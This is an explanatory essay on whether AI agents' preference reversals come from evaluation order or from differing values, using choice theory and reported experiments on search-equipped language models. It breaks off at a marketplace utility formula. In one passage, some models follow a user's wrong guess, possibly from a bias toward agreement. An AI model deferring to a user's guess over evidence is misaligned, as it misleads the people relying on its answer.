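# Whether Preference Reversals in AI Systems Come from the Order of Evaluation or from Different Values

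## What a preference reversal is, and how an AI system compares options

A preference reversal occurs when a system's choice between two options changes even though the options stay the same. For example, an AI agent might book hotel A when A comes first in the search results, and hotel B when B comes first. An agent here is a language model that works in steps and can call tools, such as a search engine, before it answers or acts. Psychologists have studied reversals in people for more than half a century. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, reported that people often chose one gamble and then put a higher price on the other. Researchers now find reversals in language models too, but disagree about the cause. The order in which the system saw the hotels or the wording of the question may have changed its choice, or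 the system may value different things on the two occasions.

The remedy for a preference reversal depends on its cause. If the order of evaluation caused it, shuffling the list and asking again is a sensible start. But if the agent gives most weight to price in one setting and to distance in another, shuffling will average over that difference and hide it.

Three made-up hotels near a conference venue are enough to illustrate most of what follows.

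| Hotel | Price per night | Walk to the venue | Guest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 25 minutes | 8.4 |
| B | $130 | 5 minutes | 8.1 |
| C | $160 | 12 minutes | 9.0 |

### Preference, ranking and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison in which someone prefers X to Y. Philosophers dispute whether a machine can have preferences. Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind, and that machines, like plants and institutions, lack them even when their behaviour looks like choice. Many economists use the word to mean only a pattern of choices. Functionalists count a preference as real if the best theory of some behaviour, including a machine's, needs it. The economists' sense is enough for studying reversals, so "the agent prefers A to B" here means that it chooses A over B with some regularity, whether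 or not it experiences anything.

A ranking orders the options from best to worst, with ties allowed, and is meant to explain the choices. It must be transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A utility is a number given to each option, with higher numbers for better options. Only the order of the numbers matters at this stage, so utilities of 3, 2 and 1 describe the ranking A, B, C just as well as 100, 7 and 0 do.

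When neither of two hotels ranks above the other, they may be tied, meaning the system values them equally, or incomparable, meaning they aren't equal either. A small discount can tell these cases apart. If A and B are tied and A cuts its price by a dollar, A is now better than it was, so it must also be better than B. If they are incomparable, the discount still doesn't rank A above B. Someone who can't weigh a twenty-minute difference in walking time against $30 won't find it any easier against $31. Numerical utilities can't represent incomparability exactly, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Some incomparability comes from missing information, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that observation or further thought may resolve it. Other cases may remain unresolved. Either way, the order of a list can affect the choice without overturning a judgment, because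 the system hadn't ranked the hotels.

### Four kinds of reversal

The hotel booking at the start is a reversal by order, because the hotels and the question stayed the same and only the sequence changed. Position bias is the tendency to choose an option based on its place when all the options appear in one list. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) documented it in three language models that compared résumés and paint colours.

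Reversals can also come from a change in the options on offer. The agent picks A when it sees only A and B, but picks B once C is added. An agent that always takes the top item of one strict ranking cannot do this, since adding C could lead it to choose C but could not move B above A. This reversal violates what choice theorists call property α, which requires that whatever someone chooses from a large set, they also choose from any smaller set that contains it. Violating it can be sensible. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a polite dinner guest leaves the apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket but takes it when there is also an orange, because she sees taking the last piece as a different act from taking one of two. Similarly, an agent that sees C at $160 could learn something about local prices, and $130 might start to look reasonable.

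Preferences can also depend on the response format, meaning whether the agent is asked for a choice, a price or a rating. An agent might book room A but name a higher figure for room B when a user asks for the most that each room is worth. This violates what Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, calls procedure invariance, the principle that preferences should not depend on the method of asking. A companion principle, description invariance, requires that preferences not depend on how the same facts are worded. For example, the agent's choice should not change if "nine in ten guests would return" is replaced with "one in ten guests would not return".

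A cycle is an odder case because the choice within each pair can stay the same. Suppose an agent compares hotels two at a time and picks whichever is better on at least two of price, rating and walking distance. A beats B on price and rating. B beats C on price and walking distance. C beats A on walking distance and rating. Each choice is defensible on its own, but no ranking of the three hotels is consistent with all of them. The rule also gives the same results whichever hotel comes first. Cycles therefore count against the view that order causes every reversal, although a system that answers partly at random will produce some cycles by chance.

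### How a language model answers a comparison

A language model receives a prompt, a text containing the request, the descriptions of the hotels and usually an instruction about the form of the answer. One hotel has to be described before another, so no layout is neutral. The model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. A sampling step draws one piece and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the model nearly always gives its most likely answer. At higher settings, the same prompt can yield A on one run and B on the next, and that difference alone is noise. An experimenter can claim a reversal from such data only if changing the order shifts how often the model chooses each hotel.

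Running every test at temperature zero removes the noise but can conceal a preference, as Yin and colleagues show with a small invented example. In a version with hotels, A is worth 5.0 to the system, B is worth 5.1, and whichever hotel comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. At temperature zero, A wins when it comes first (5.2 against 5.1) and B wins when it comes first (5.3 against 5.0). Each hotel is chosen half the time, so the system looks indifferent even though it values B slightly more.

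If we add random noise, drawn uniformly from −0.4 to +0.4, to the first hotel's score, A wins 62.5% of the time when it comes first, and B wins 87.5% of the time when it does. Over both orders, B gets 62.5% of the bookings, which reveals the preference for B that the bonus had masked. The example assumes that the model contains something like a score. Yin and colleagues use such a score only for intuition and do not claim that the models have a utility function of this kind.

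### How an agent's search differs

An agent seldom starts with all three hotels. It writes a query, and the search tool returns a page of results with a short snippet for each. The agent opens some of the results, may search again, and eventually stops searching and answers.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built a small, controlled version of this loop. Their agents had a keyword search that returned nine-word snippets and a reader that opened one document in full. Each run had a fixed budget of 3, 8 or 12 tool calls, depending on the experiment, and both searching and opening documents counted against it. An agent that used up its budget had to answer with what it had. The collections held only 19 to 29 short documents about fictional names and relationships, so the models could gain little from memory.

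The call budget can matter a good deal. In the three-call experiment, the first page of results held three documents, and after one search the agent could open at most two of them. An agent choosing among three hotels with the same budget would have to decide with at least one hotel's page unread, whatever its values.

The tool sets the order of results on the page. The agent chooses what to search for, which results to open and in what sequence, and when to stop. Search order, the sequence in which an agent finds and inspects options over several steps, depends on both. An experimenter can test whether page order affects the choice by swapping two results, as Xiao and Yu did, and comparing the final answers. It is harder to tell whether the agent's own steps affected its choice. If it opened B before A and then booked B, seeing B first may have helped B, or the agent may have already favoured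 B from the snippet and opened it first for that reason.

A place at the top of the page may also be informative. Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, mention search engines as a case where position can reflect popularity or relevance, and so be evidence of quality. An agent that books the top result for that reason has different beliefs about the hotels when the list changes, though its values can stay the same.

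Order can affect a choice even when nobody supplied a list. Rubinstein and Salant allow for "virtual" lists, in which options come to mind one after another, as when a researcher wonders which journal to submit to. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) looks for something similar in language models, using puzzles with more than one correct solution. It proposes a search that fills in one item at a time, tries the remaining values in their stated order, backs up when nothing fits, and stops at the first complete solution. This procedure predicts which solution a model tends to give, but it describes only behaviour, and the model's internal computation may be very different. Still, an agent that has to name a hotel from memory could be affected by the order in which hotels come up, even though experimenters can't see that order.

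### The rival explanations

In *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023), a rational chooser has preferences over the options, knows which options are available, and picks the best of them. A reversal may mean that something is wrong with the preferences, but it may equally mean that the preferences are fine and the chooser either didn't know which options were available or didn't pick the best one.

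An agent with a fixed ranking of B over A over C will still book hotel A if it never opens B's page, or if it follows a threshold rule and A is the first hotel it finds that is good enough. An agent that ranks A and B equally might take whichever comes first. In all these cases, the ranking is the same on both occasions, and the reversal comes from a procedure that depends on order. "Different values" would mean a different ranking, and the reversal is not evidence of one.

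Another possibility is that the ranking itself depends on the framing. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, define a frame as observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but still affects the choice, such as the order of names on a ballot or a retailer's default option. In one class of their models, each frame triggers its own ranking. For example, an agent might rank by distance when a results page opens with a map, and by price when it opens with a price chart. It is then fair to say that the agent has different values in the two cases, although those values last only as long as the frame does.

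The system might instead have several stable rankings. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler describe a chooser who sorts the possible sets of options into groups and applies one ranking to each group. An agent might rank hotels by price when all of them are budget hotels, and by guest rating when the list includes an expensive one. Such an agent has different values in the literal sense, and someone who knows which ranking applies to which group can predict its choices. But with three hotels, three rankings, each with a different hotel on top, can account for any pattern of choices, so the explanation is informative only if it specifies in advance which ranking applies to which group.

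The system may also have no ranking at all. Slovic argues that people often construct their preferences while answering. If a language model does the same, its choice comes from the particular text in the prompt, and it is a mistake to ask whether its values differed between two occasions, since there were none to compare. A milder version seems more plausible on its face, in which the system ranks both A and B above C but has no settled preference between A and B. The strong version is easy to test. If the system keeps choosing B over A under every order, wording and response format, then something stable is producing that result.

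These explanations overlap. Salant and Rubinstein point out that the threshold rule also fits their model, in which each frame has its own ranking. For any list, a ranking can put the good-enough hotels at the top, in list order, so that the highest-ranked hotel is the one the threshold rule picks. The same bookings are therefore consistent with either fixed values and a search that stops early or a new ranking for every list.

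The ambiguity is worse when an observer doesn't know the frame. Salant and Rubinstein prove that, under a condition on how choices from separate sets combine, rankings triggered by the frame and a single ranking with incomparable options produce the same record of which options someone ever chose from each set. An experimenter can't distinguish the two from a log that records only that an agent booked A twice and B twice. It could help to also record the order of the results, the pages the agent opened and the point at which it stopped.

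## How one fixed ranking can produce reversals in a sequence

Suppose an agent considers the three hotels one at a time and gives A a utility of 7, B a utility of 9 and C a utility of 4. It dislikes high prices and long walks, and cares little about guest ratings. Even though these utilities are fixed, which hotel it books depends on how it goes through the list.

### The threshold rule

Herbert Simon described the classic procedure of this kind in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Economists of the time assumed that a chooser could rank every possible outcome and knew which outcomes each option would bring, or at least their probabilities. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such computations in situations of any complexity. He proposed a much cruder scale, on which an outcome is either satisfactory or not.

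Simon's example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. One could object that a scale that treats $16,000 and $25,000 alike ignores the fact that $25,000 is plainly better. Simon answers that offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before he hears the next. Such a seller can prefer $25,000 to $16,000 and still accept $16,000 rather than wait for a higher offer.

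An agent that follows the threshold rule inspects hotels in sequence and books the first whose utility reaches the threshold. The table shows which hotel it books for each possible order. In the last column, the threshold starts at 8 and drops to 4 after the first rejection.

| Order of inspection | Threshold 6 | Threshold 8 | Threshold 8, then 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | B |
| A, C, B | A | B | C |
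| B, A, C | B | B | B |
| B, C, A | B | B | B |
| C, A, B | A | B | A |
| C, B, A | B | B | B |

With a threshold of 6, both A and B are good enough, and the agent books whichever it meets first. Changing the order can therefore produce a preference reversal even though the agent's utilities stay the same. With a threshold of 8, only B is good enough, so the agent books it in either order. An agent that always accepts the first offer is the extreme case, with a threshold of 4 or less.

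Simon expected the threshold, which he called the aspiration level, to rise when satisfactory options were easy to find and fall when they were hard to find. *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024) describes a seller who lowers her acceptable price after a run of low bids. In the last column of the table, the threshold falls in this way, and in the order A, C, B the agent turns down A and then books C, the worst of the three. It would do better to go back to A, but a house seller often can't go back to an earlier bidder. Simon also mentions responding to failure by looking for more options, so an agent could run a new search and leave its threshold unchanged.

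Thresholds can also apply to several criteria at once. Simon notes that someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige may have no common scale for the three but can still set a minimum for each. Similarly, an agent that wants a hotel under $170, within a 15-minute walk and rated at least 8.0 would take B or C, whichever came first, without having ranked one above the other. A reversal that fits a threshold rule therefore doesn't prove that the agent has a complete ranking.

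### How the threshold rule looks from outside

Rubinstein and Salant worked out which ways of choosing from a list amount to having a ranking. Their main axiom is partition independence. Write D(L) for the option that the agent chooses from list L. For any two lists L1 and L2 with no option in common, the axiom requires that

D(L1 followed by L2) = D(D(L1), D(L2)).

If the agent splits a results page in two, picks a winner from each part and then chooses between the winners, it must choose the same hotel as it would by going through the whole page. Rubinstein and Salant prove that this condition holds exactly when deleting an option the agent did not choose never changes its choice.

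Their main theorem is that a choice rule satisfies partition independence if and only if it picks the highest-ranked option on each list, using a fixed ranking and a fixed way of breaking ties. Each group of tied options is labeled "first" or "last". If several options tie for the top of a list, the agent takes the first or the last of them to appear, according to their label. Only one ranking fits any given rule of this kind.

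An observer can work out that ranking by showing each pair of hotels in both orders. If A wins both times, A ranks above B. If the hotel shown first wins both times, the two are tied with the label "first", and if the hotel shown second wins both times, the label is "last".

For the agent with a threshold of 6, this test puts A and B in a tie and C below them. More generally, a threshold rule looks like a ranking with two groups, the good-enough options and all the others. But the agent values B at 9 and A at 7, so its own utilities contain no tie. The ranking that the theorem recovers describes the choices exactly, but it may differ from the one the agent started with.

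In Rubinstein and Salant's version of the rule, an agent that finds nothing good enough takes the last option on the list, which is why the group of options that aren't good enough is labeled "last". If the threshold is 8 and B is full, the agent books C from the list A, C, although it has just looked at A and values it more. An agent with the same utilities and threshold that went back for the best hotel it had seen would book A in either order.

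Partition independence also limits which reversals can occur. If whichever hotel is listed first is chosen between A and B, and also between B and a fourth hotel D, the same must be true between A and D. If lists come in random order, adding an option can never raise another option's share of choices. The threshold rule satisfies both limits, but some other procedures with fixed utilities don't.

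### Keep the current option unless the next is better

An agent can apply any rule that satisfies partition independence through a series of pairwise comparisons. It compares the first hotel with the second, keeps the winner, compares that with the third, and so on through the list. When the ranking has no ties, this procedure gives the same result in every order, because the agent keeps B, the top-ranked hotel, once it reaches it. Pairwise elimination therefore does not cause reversals by itself.

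If A and B are tied, the order in which an agent sees them determines which one it ends up with. An agent that switches only for something better keeps whichever came first, while one that switches for anything at least as good ends up with whichever came last. Neither agent loses anything by its own ranking.

Incomparable options are more troublesome. Suppose the agent can't rank A against B, and A is listed at $100 on one site and $99 on another. It prefers the $99 listing to the $100 one but can't rank either against B. If it switches only when the next option is better than the one it holds, the order may decide between A and B, but the agent will never end up with an option worse than another on the list. Because every switch is an improvement, an earlier option that was better than its final choice would also have been better than whatever it held at the time, so it would have switched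 then.

An agent that switches unless the next option is worse has no such protection. If it is offered the $99 listing, then B, then the $100 listing, it moves to B because B isn't worse than the $99 listing, and then to the $100 listing because that isn't worse than B. It ends up paying a dollar more for a room it already had. This couldn't happen if B were tied with the $100 listing, because the $99 listing would then be better than B and the agent wouldn't switch to B.

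The agent described earlier, which picks the hotel that is better on two of three criteria, has no ranking because its preferences form a cycle. If it goes through the three hotels by pairwise elimination, the last hotel wins in all six orders. Order doesn't affect any single comparison, though an observer might call the result a bias towards recent items.

Rubinstein and Salant also describe an agent that gives a bonus to the option it is holding. If the bonus is 4, a new hotel must beat the current one by more than 4 to replace it. The agent then keeps whichever of A and B it meets first, as it would with a threshold of 6. But if it meets C before A, it keeps C, because A's value of 7 doesn't exceed C's 4 plus the bonus of 4.

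Because of the bonus, C can change the outcome even when it loses. From the list A, B, the agent books A. From the list C, A, B, it books B, because C beats A and then loses to B. This violates partition independence. If all orders are equally likely, adding C raises B's share of bookings from one half to two thirds, although the agent never books C from the full list. The agent's utilities stay the same, but someone who saw only those shares might conclude that C had changed what the agent values.

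People may give a small bonus of this kind. Rubinstein and Salant cite an experiment by Liu and Simonson in which participants saw ten products and decided at each step whether to keep their current pick or replace it. Among those who went on to buy, about 14% bought the first product and 18% bought the second. If position made no difference, each would have been bought by 10%. Breaking ties in favor of the earlier product could produce the same pattern.

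### When values set the order

In the examples so far, something outside the agent fixes the sequence. Simon admitted that he had no theory of how people choose the order in which they examine options. A chess player who finds a forced mate generally plays it without checking for another, so when there are two, his move depends on which he notices first.

People seem to have habits in the order they examine options. Rubinstein and Salant asked 131 students to imagine editing a law journal, with time to read only three of seven arbitrarily numbered papers. The students chose paper 1 in 79% of cases and paper 5 in 14%, and 39% of them picked exactly papers 1, 2 and 3. Even if an editor would have ranked paper 5 best, it would usually lose because the editor would not have read it.

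In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) worked out the order in which a searcher should open a set of closed boxes. Each box holds an unknown reward and has an opening cost, and the searcher knows how likely each possible reward is. She can open the boxes in any order, stop whenever she likes and keep the best reward she has found. For a booking agent, a box is a hotel's page, the reward is how good the hotel turns out to be, and the cost is a tool call.

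Each box has a reservation value z. When rewards come without delay, z solves

c = E[max(x − z, 0)],

where c is the cost of opening the box, x is the reward inside and E stands for the average. The right-hand side is the average improvement that the box offers to someone who already has z in hand. At exactly z, the cost of opening the box equals the expected gain. Weitzman proved that the searcher does best by always opening the closed box with the highest z, and stopping once her best reward so far exceeds the z of every closed box.

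Take a box that costs 10 to open and pays 100 or 0 with equal chance. Only the 100 can improve on what the searcher has, so 10 = ½ × (100 − z), which gives z = 80. To check, suppose she already holds 80. Opening the box leaves her with 100 or 80, an average of 90, which is 80 after subtracting the cost.

A second, safer box also costs 10 to open and pays 60 or 50 with equal chance. Its average reward is 55, compared with 50 for the risky box, but its reservation value is only 45, so a searcher following Weitzman's rule opens the risky box first. She gains 62.5 on average after costs, because half the time she finds 100 and can stop. If she started with the safe box, she would gain only 57.5, because neither 60 nor 50 is enough to make her stop, and she would pay to open the risky box anyway. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) explains a similar example by noting that opening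 the box that looks worse gives the searcher more information about what to do next.

The first page an agent opens may therefore not be for the hotel it expects to like most. Weitzman points out that z depends only on the upper end of the possible rewards, so reshuffling the rewards below z does not change it.

Order and values are not fully separate causes, because an agent's values can affect which hotels it inspects and in what order. Suppose some search snippets leave out the guest rating but give the price. An agent that cares a lot about ratings has reason to open those pages early, since one of those hotels could be excellent. An agent that cares only about price has nothing to learn from opening them.

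Shuffling the results page wouldn't change this kind of search unless position affected the resources needed to open a page or the agent's beliefs about what was on it. Order can also matter when reservation values tie, which is likely if all the snippets look alike. Weitzman's rule then becomes a threshold rule, in which the agent opens pages until a reward exceeds their shared reservation value, z.

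For example, suppose that each unopened page is equally likely to reveal a hotel worth 4, 7 or 9, whatever the other pages contain. If opening a page subtracts 4/3 from the agent's payoff, the threshold is 6, and the agent books A or B depending on which it finds first. This reversal is not a mistake, because the agent stops at A only when opening another page would subtract more than it could expect to gain. If opening a page subtracts only 1/3, the threshold rises to 8 and the reversal disappears.

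Weitzman warned that his rule depends heavily on its assumptions, which include that the boxes' contents are independent and that there is no binding time limit. Real hotel searches can break both, since one hotel's price is evidence about local prices and many agents have a fixed limit on tool calls. The rule also requires the searcher to open a box before taking it, whereas an agent can book a hotel from a snippet. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, drops that requirement and finds that both the order of inspection and the stopping point can change. In the example above, the safe box is worth 55 if the searcher can take it unopened, but only 45 if the searcher must pay to look inside first.

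### People searching for the largest sum

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, tested the threshold rule on students at New York University. The students chose from lists of 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money, each written in words as a string of three or seven additions and subtractions. The researchers could expect the students to prefer more money to less, so they knew the ranking in advance and could attribute any poor choice to the search or the arithmetic.

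In the first experiment, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They failed to choose the largest amount almost 38% of the time and gave up an average of $3.12 a round. The failure rate ranged from 7% with ten simple sums to 65% with forty complicated ones.

These final choices did not show whether the students had stopped early or miscalculated, so Caplin and colleagues also recorded provisional choices in a second experiment. The 76 students could change their selection as often as they liked during a two-minute round. Their payment depended on what they had selected at a random moment, and they learned which moment only afterwards. This gave them a reason to always keep the best amount they had found so far selected.

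Across 1,066 rounds, the students mostly switched from smaller amounts to larger ones, as they would if they worked out one sum fully before moving to the next. For 68 of the 76 students, this pattern was stronger than in 95% of simulations of a student who switched at random. The estimated amount at which students stopped searching ranged from $6.36 for lists of ten complicated sums to $15.54 for lists of forty simple ones. Students continued below this threshold and stopped above it in about 86% of decisions with simple sums and 78% with complicated ones, compared with the 50% expected if they had stopped arbitrarily.

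Caplin and colleagues also considered whether students looked at every sum but got some wrong. They fitted a model of such errors to the students' final choices. The model predicted that students choosing among forty complicated sums would miss the best option 44% of the time, but they missed it 81% of the time. It also predicted that students would switch to smaller amounts more often than they did.

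Position affected the results as the threshold rule predicts. About 53% of the students searched mainly from the top of the screen to the bottom, and they did worse when the largest amount was further down. In a third experiment, the sums on a list varied in difficulty, and students tended to start with the easier ones as well as those near the top. Weitzman's rule also puts the easy sums first, because z is higher for sums that take less effort to inspect.

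But the students didn't search optimally in every respect. They set a higher threshold for longer lists, although in the researchers' model of optimal search the threshold doesn't depend on the length of the list. Payment also depended on a random moment in the round, so later effort was less likely to count and the students should have become less demanding as the round went on. The researchers found no sign of this. They suggest that the students may have been following a rule of thumb, as Simon had proposed. The researchers estimated a single threshold for all students facing the same type of list, so the estimates are better evidence about the group than about any one student.

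Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) found something similar when they tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure. People were good at picking the best of the items they had looked at, but they looked more often at certain parts of the display, which biased their choices.

### Which rules can select a strictly worse option

An agent can choose a hotel that is worse than one it never inspected or one it inspected and passed over. The procedures differ most on the second possibility.

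| Procedure | Worse than a hotel it never inspected? | Worse than a hotel it inspected? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, something is good enough | Yes | No |
| Fixed threshold, nothing is good enough, take the last | No, it inspects them all | Yes |
| Falling threshold, no going back | Yes | Yes |
| Weitzman's rule | Yes | No |
| Switch only for something better | No, it inspects them all | No |
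| Switch unless the next is worse, some options incomparable | No, it inspects them all | Yes |
| Bonus for the current option | No, it inspects them all | Yes |

Two of these procedures limit how bad the choice can be. An agent with a fixed threshold loses at most the gap between the best option's value and the threshold, as long as some option on the list meets the threshold. With a threshold of 6, it can book A instead of B, but it never books C when A or B is on the list. An agent that gives a bonus to its current option loses at most the size of the bonus.

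The record of which pages the agent opened can help distinguish the threshold rule from Weitzman's. Dean (2017) notes in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* that choices alone can't test the threshold rule, but a record of the search can, because the rule predicts that the agent will choose the last option it inspected unless it has inspected everything.

Weitzman's rule allows the agent to turn back before opening every box. Suppose it finds a reward of 60 and the next box has a reservation value of 70. It opens that box and finds nothing, and the remaining boxes all have reservation values of 40 or less, so it goes back and takes the 60. If a log shows an agent returning to an earlier hotel with pages still unread, that is therefore evidence against a fixed threshold but consistent with Weitzman's rule.

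## Search order in tool-using agents

Xiao and Yu kept logs of this kind for ten language models, using 1,000 invented document collections. They kept the question, documents and number of tool calls the same within each comparison. Every question had a correct answer, so the agent had the same aim each time, and a change in its answer could not come from a change in its values.

### Swapping two search results

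One question was who directed the fictional Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents in the collection named Ines Ashdown, the correct answer, and two named Maren Morrow. The other fifteen were irrelevant. The agent's first search returned one document for each candidate and one irrelevant document. Xiao and Yu ran 200 such questions twice per model, with a limit of three tool calls. In one run, the wrong candidate's document appeared above the correct candidate's, and in the other the two were swapped.

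In nine of the ten models, putting the wrong document first raised the share of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. The tenth, Fable 5, returned so many empty responses that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The table also includes results from giving the models all the evidence in one prompt, so that they didn't need to search.

| Model | Rise in wrong answers, active search (points) | Rise in wrong answers, all evidence at once (points) | Searches that ended without a choice |
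|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 41% |
| Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 64% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 67% |
| Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 14% |
| Fable 5 | 9.6 (uncertain) | 0.0 | 27% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |

The last column affects how to read the first, because many agents reported that the sources conflicted and declined to pick a candidate, and Xiao and Yu counted those runs as not adopting the wrong answer. This can make a model look less sensitive to order than it is. GLM-5, which had the smallest effect in the table, gave an answer in only about 9% of runs with the wrong document first and 14% of runs with the correct one first. The published counts imply that when it did answer, it nearly always named the wrong candidate if the wrong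 document came first and almost never did if the correct one came first, so it followed the first document almost every time.

### The same question with all the evidence in one prompt

For the comparison without search, Xiao and Yu removed the tools and put the full text of all five relevant documents in the prompt. They again varied whether a wrong or a correct document came first. Only Qwen3-Next showed a detectable rise in wrong answers. For the other nine models, the results were precise enough to make an effect of more than five points in either direction unlikely.

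The two conditions differ in more than whether the model searches, so the comparison doesn't show that searching makes models sensitive to order. A model with all five documents can see that three name Ashdown and two name Morrow. An agent that searches once and opens both relevant results has one document for each candidate and no majority to go by. The wording of the documents gave little help either. When Xiao and Yu showed Haiku 4.5 pairs of opposing texts without the question and asked which belonged to an unnamed group, it was right 59% of the time, not much better than guessing.

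An agent in that position has two nearly tied candidates, and it may pick the first to break the tie. The order effect may come from so little evidence, and it might also appear in a single prompt that contained only those two documents. Xiao and Yu present the result only as a comparison of two whole settings. They also shuffled the remaining documents separately for each version of the full prompt, so the first document wasn't the only difference between versions.

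Order may still have mattered in the full prompt. GLM-5 gave 73 correct answers out of 200 when a correct document came first and 60 when a wrong one did. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 141 and 125. When a wrong document came first, the models declined to choose more often, so the number of wrong answers hardly changed. The differences in correct answers are small enough to be chance, but they are in the direction an order effect would produce.

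An earlier version of the search experiment hints that the call limit increased the effect of order on Opus 5. Its software checked the three-call limit only once per turn, so an agent could exceed it by sending several calls together. Order shifted Opus 5's wrong answers by 7 points in that version, and by 36 points once the researchers enforced the limit on every call. For the other models, the stricter limit changed the effect by 8 points or less, perhaps because they seldom sent calls in batches.

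### What the agents opened and what they concluded

Both candidates' documents always appeared on the first page, so any difference in what the agents knew must have come from later steps. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened the correct one in only 58 of 200 runs. It gave the wrong answer in none of those 58 runs, but in 43% of the other 142. MiniMax M2.5 opened the correct document in 181 of 200 runs and still gave the wrong answer in 66% of them. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the correct document in 193 runs and gave the wrong answer in 69% of them.

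Opus 5's errors look like those of an agent that books hotel A without opening B's page. MiniMax had usually read both sides, so its errors need another explanation. The threshold rule fits them poorly, because an agent that accepted the first document as good enough would have had no reason to open the other. A rule that breaks ties in favor of the first candidate would fit better, and so would a bonus for the candidate the agent already has in mind.

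The 58 runs don't establish that Opus 5 would stop making these errors if it always opened the second result, because Opus 5 chose when to open it. The nine-word snippets often revealed the candidate's name, so Opus 5 may have opened the correct document mainly in runs where it already leaned towards the correct answer. The count of wrong answers is also slightly imprecise, because it includes any incorrect answer that mentions the wrong candidate's full name, even if the agent settled on someone else. Removing the miscounts that Xiao and Yu found lowers Opus 5's 43% to 37%.

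### How earlier steps narrow later ones

In the experiments so far, the search tool determined which result came first. An agent's own queries also affect what it finds, and Xiao and Yu tested two ways a poor start might narrow those queries.

One set of questions required several steps, such as finding the organization that the curator of the Norwick Trials had founded. The correct route led from the curator, Dagny Hollman, to Cobalt Laboratories. Another route, unrelated to the answer, led through the event's organizing committee to a different company. Some runs began with a made-up record of ten searches along this wrong route, and others with an equally long record of irrelevant searches. The agent could then make twelve calls of its own, and the researchers checked whether any of its searches returned mostly documents from the correct route.

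With no record of earlier searches, every model tested found the correct route in every run. After ten irrelevant searches, Qwen3-Next's success rate fell to 87%, while the others stayed at 100%. After ten searches along the dead end, Qwen3-Next found the correct route in only 23.5% of runs, and the rates for seven other models were 3.6 to 17.4 points lower than after irrelevant searches. MiniMax M2.5, the model most affected by the order of results, showed no drop. Sensitivity to order therefore doesn't appear to be a single trait that varies in strength between models.

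Describing the earlier searches as another assistant's work made no detectable difference, so there is little support here for the idea that agents persist with a losing course because they chose it themselves, as people often do. The content of the record seems to matter more. An agent that happens to begin with hotels near the station could likewise keep searching there, and someone who saw only the booking might conclude that it values being near the station.

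Xiao and Yu also tried a version without a made-up record, in which the tool steered the agent's first five searches towards the dead end. Qwen3-Next made a sixth search in only 25 of 200 runs, but found the correct route in 24 of those. Opus 5 made a sixth search in 199 runs and found the correct route in 85% of them. An agent can therefore miss the correct route because it stops early, even if it would have changed direction on its next search.

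A user's guess can also narrow a search. In another set of questions, the user named a wrong candidate, said they were unsure and asked the agent to check. The collection held three documents for each side, and the agent had eight calls. The guess raised the share of GPT-5.6 Luna's queries containing that candidate's name from 14% to 79%. The share of runs in which Luna's searches returned any evidence against the guess fell from 76% to 20.5%, and its accuracy fell by 43.5 points.

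Luna followed the guess in only 12% of the 41 runs in which it opened the opposing evidence, and GPT-5.6 Sol never followed it in 66 such runs. These two models lost accuracy mostly through the queries they wrote before reading anything. Qwen3-Next usually had the opposing evidence in its search results but opened it less often, in 25.5% of runs instead of 58%. MiniMax M2.5 opened it in about two thirds of runs but still followed the guess in 45% of those. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy.

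Part of Luna's narrowing came from the search tool, which matched keywords, so a query naming a candidate tended to return documents about that candidate. The models may also have treated the user as a reliable source or been biased toward agreement. When Xiao and Yu asked the agents to make their own guess before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent, but those guesses also differed in content and were sometimes right.

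An instruction to look for evidence against the leading answer helped most of the affected models. It raised accuracy by 30 points for Luna and 40 for Sol, which found the opposing documents more often. GLM-5 also gained 30 points, though it opened almost the same documents as before. MiniMax M2.5 opened the opposing evidence more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. Getting an agent to look at more hotels may likewise help little if the problem is how it compares them.

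### From questions of fact to choices of taste

These results show that the path of a search can change an agent's conclusion while its aim stays the same. So if an agent books A on one occasion and B on another after searching in a different order, the reversal alone is weak evidence that its values changed.

This may happen more or less often in choices of taste. It could be less common because the agents in the first experiment often had one short document against another and little reason to favor either, whereas an agent that cares a great deal about walking distance has a clear reason to choose B over A, whichever it sees first. It could be more common because another document can settle a factual question, such as who directed a symposium, but not how to weigh $30 against a twenty-minute walk.

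A high place in the results could be a good reason to trust one of two contradictory sources, but it is weak evidence of what a particular hotel guest wants. Xiao and Yu also used documents with a median length of 17 or 18 words, much shorter than most hotel pages.

### Taking the first offer

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, studied agents that made purchases. They built a simulated market in which one set of agents shops for customers and another represents restaurants or building contractors. A shopping agent searches for businesses, sends them messages, receives proposals and pays for one. The customer's utility from a purchase is

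U = V × F − P,

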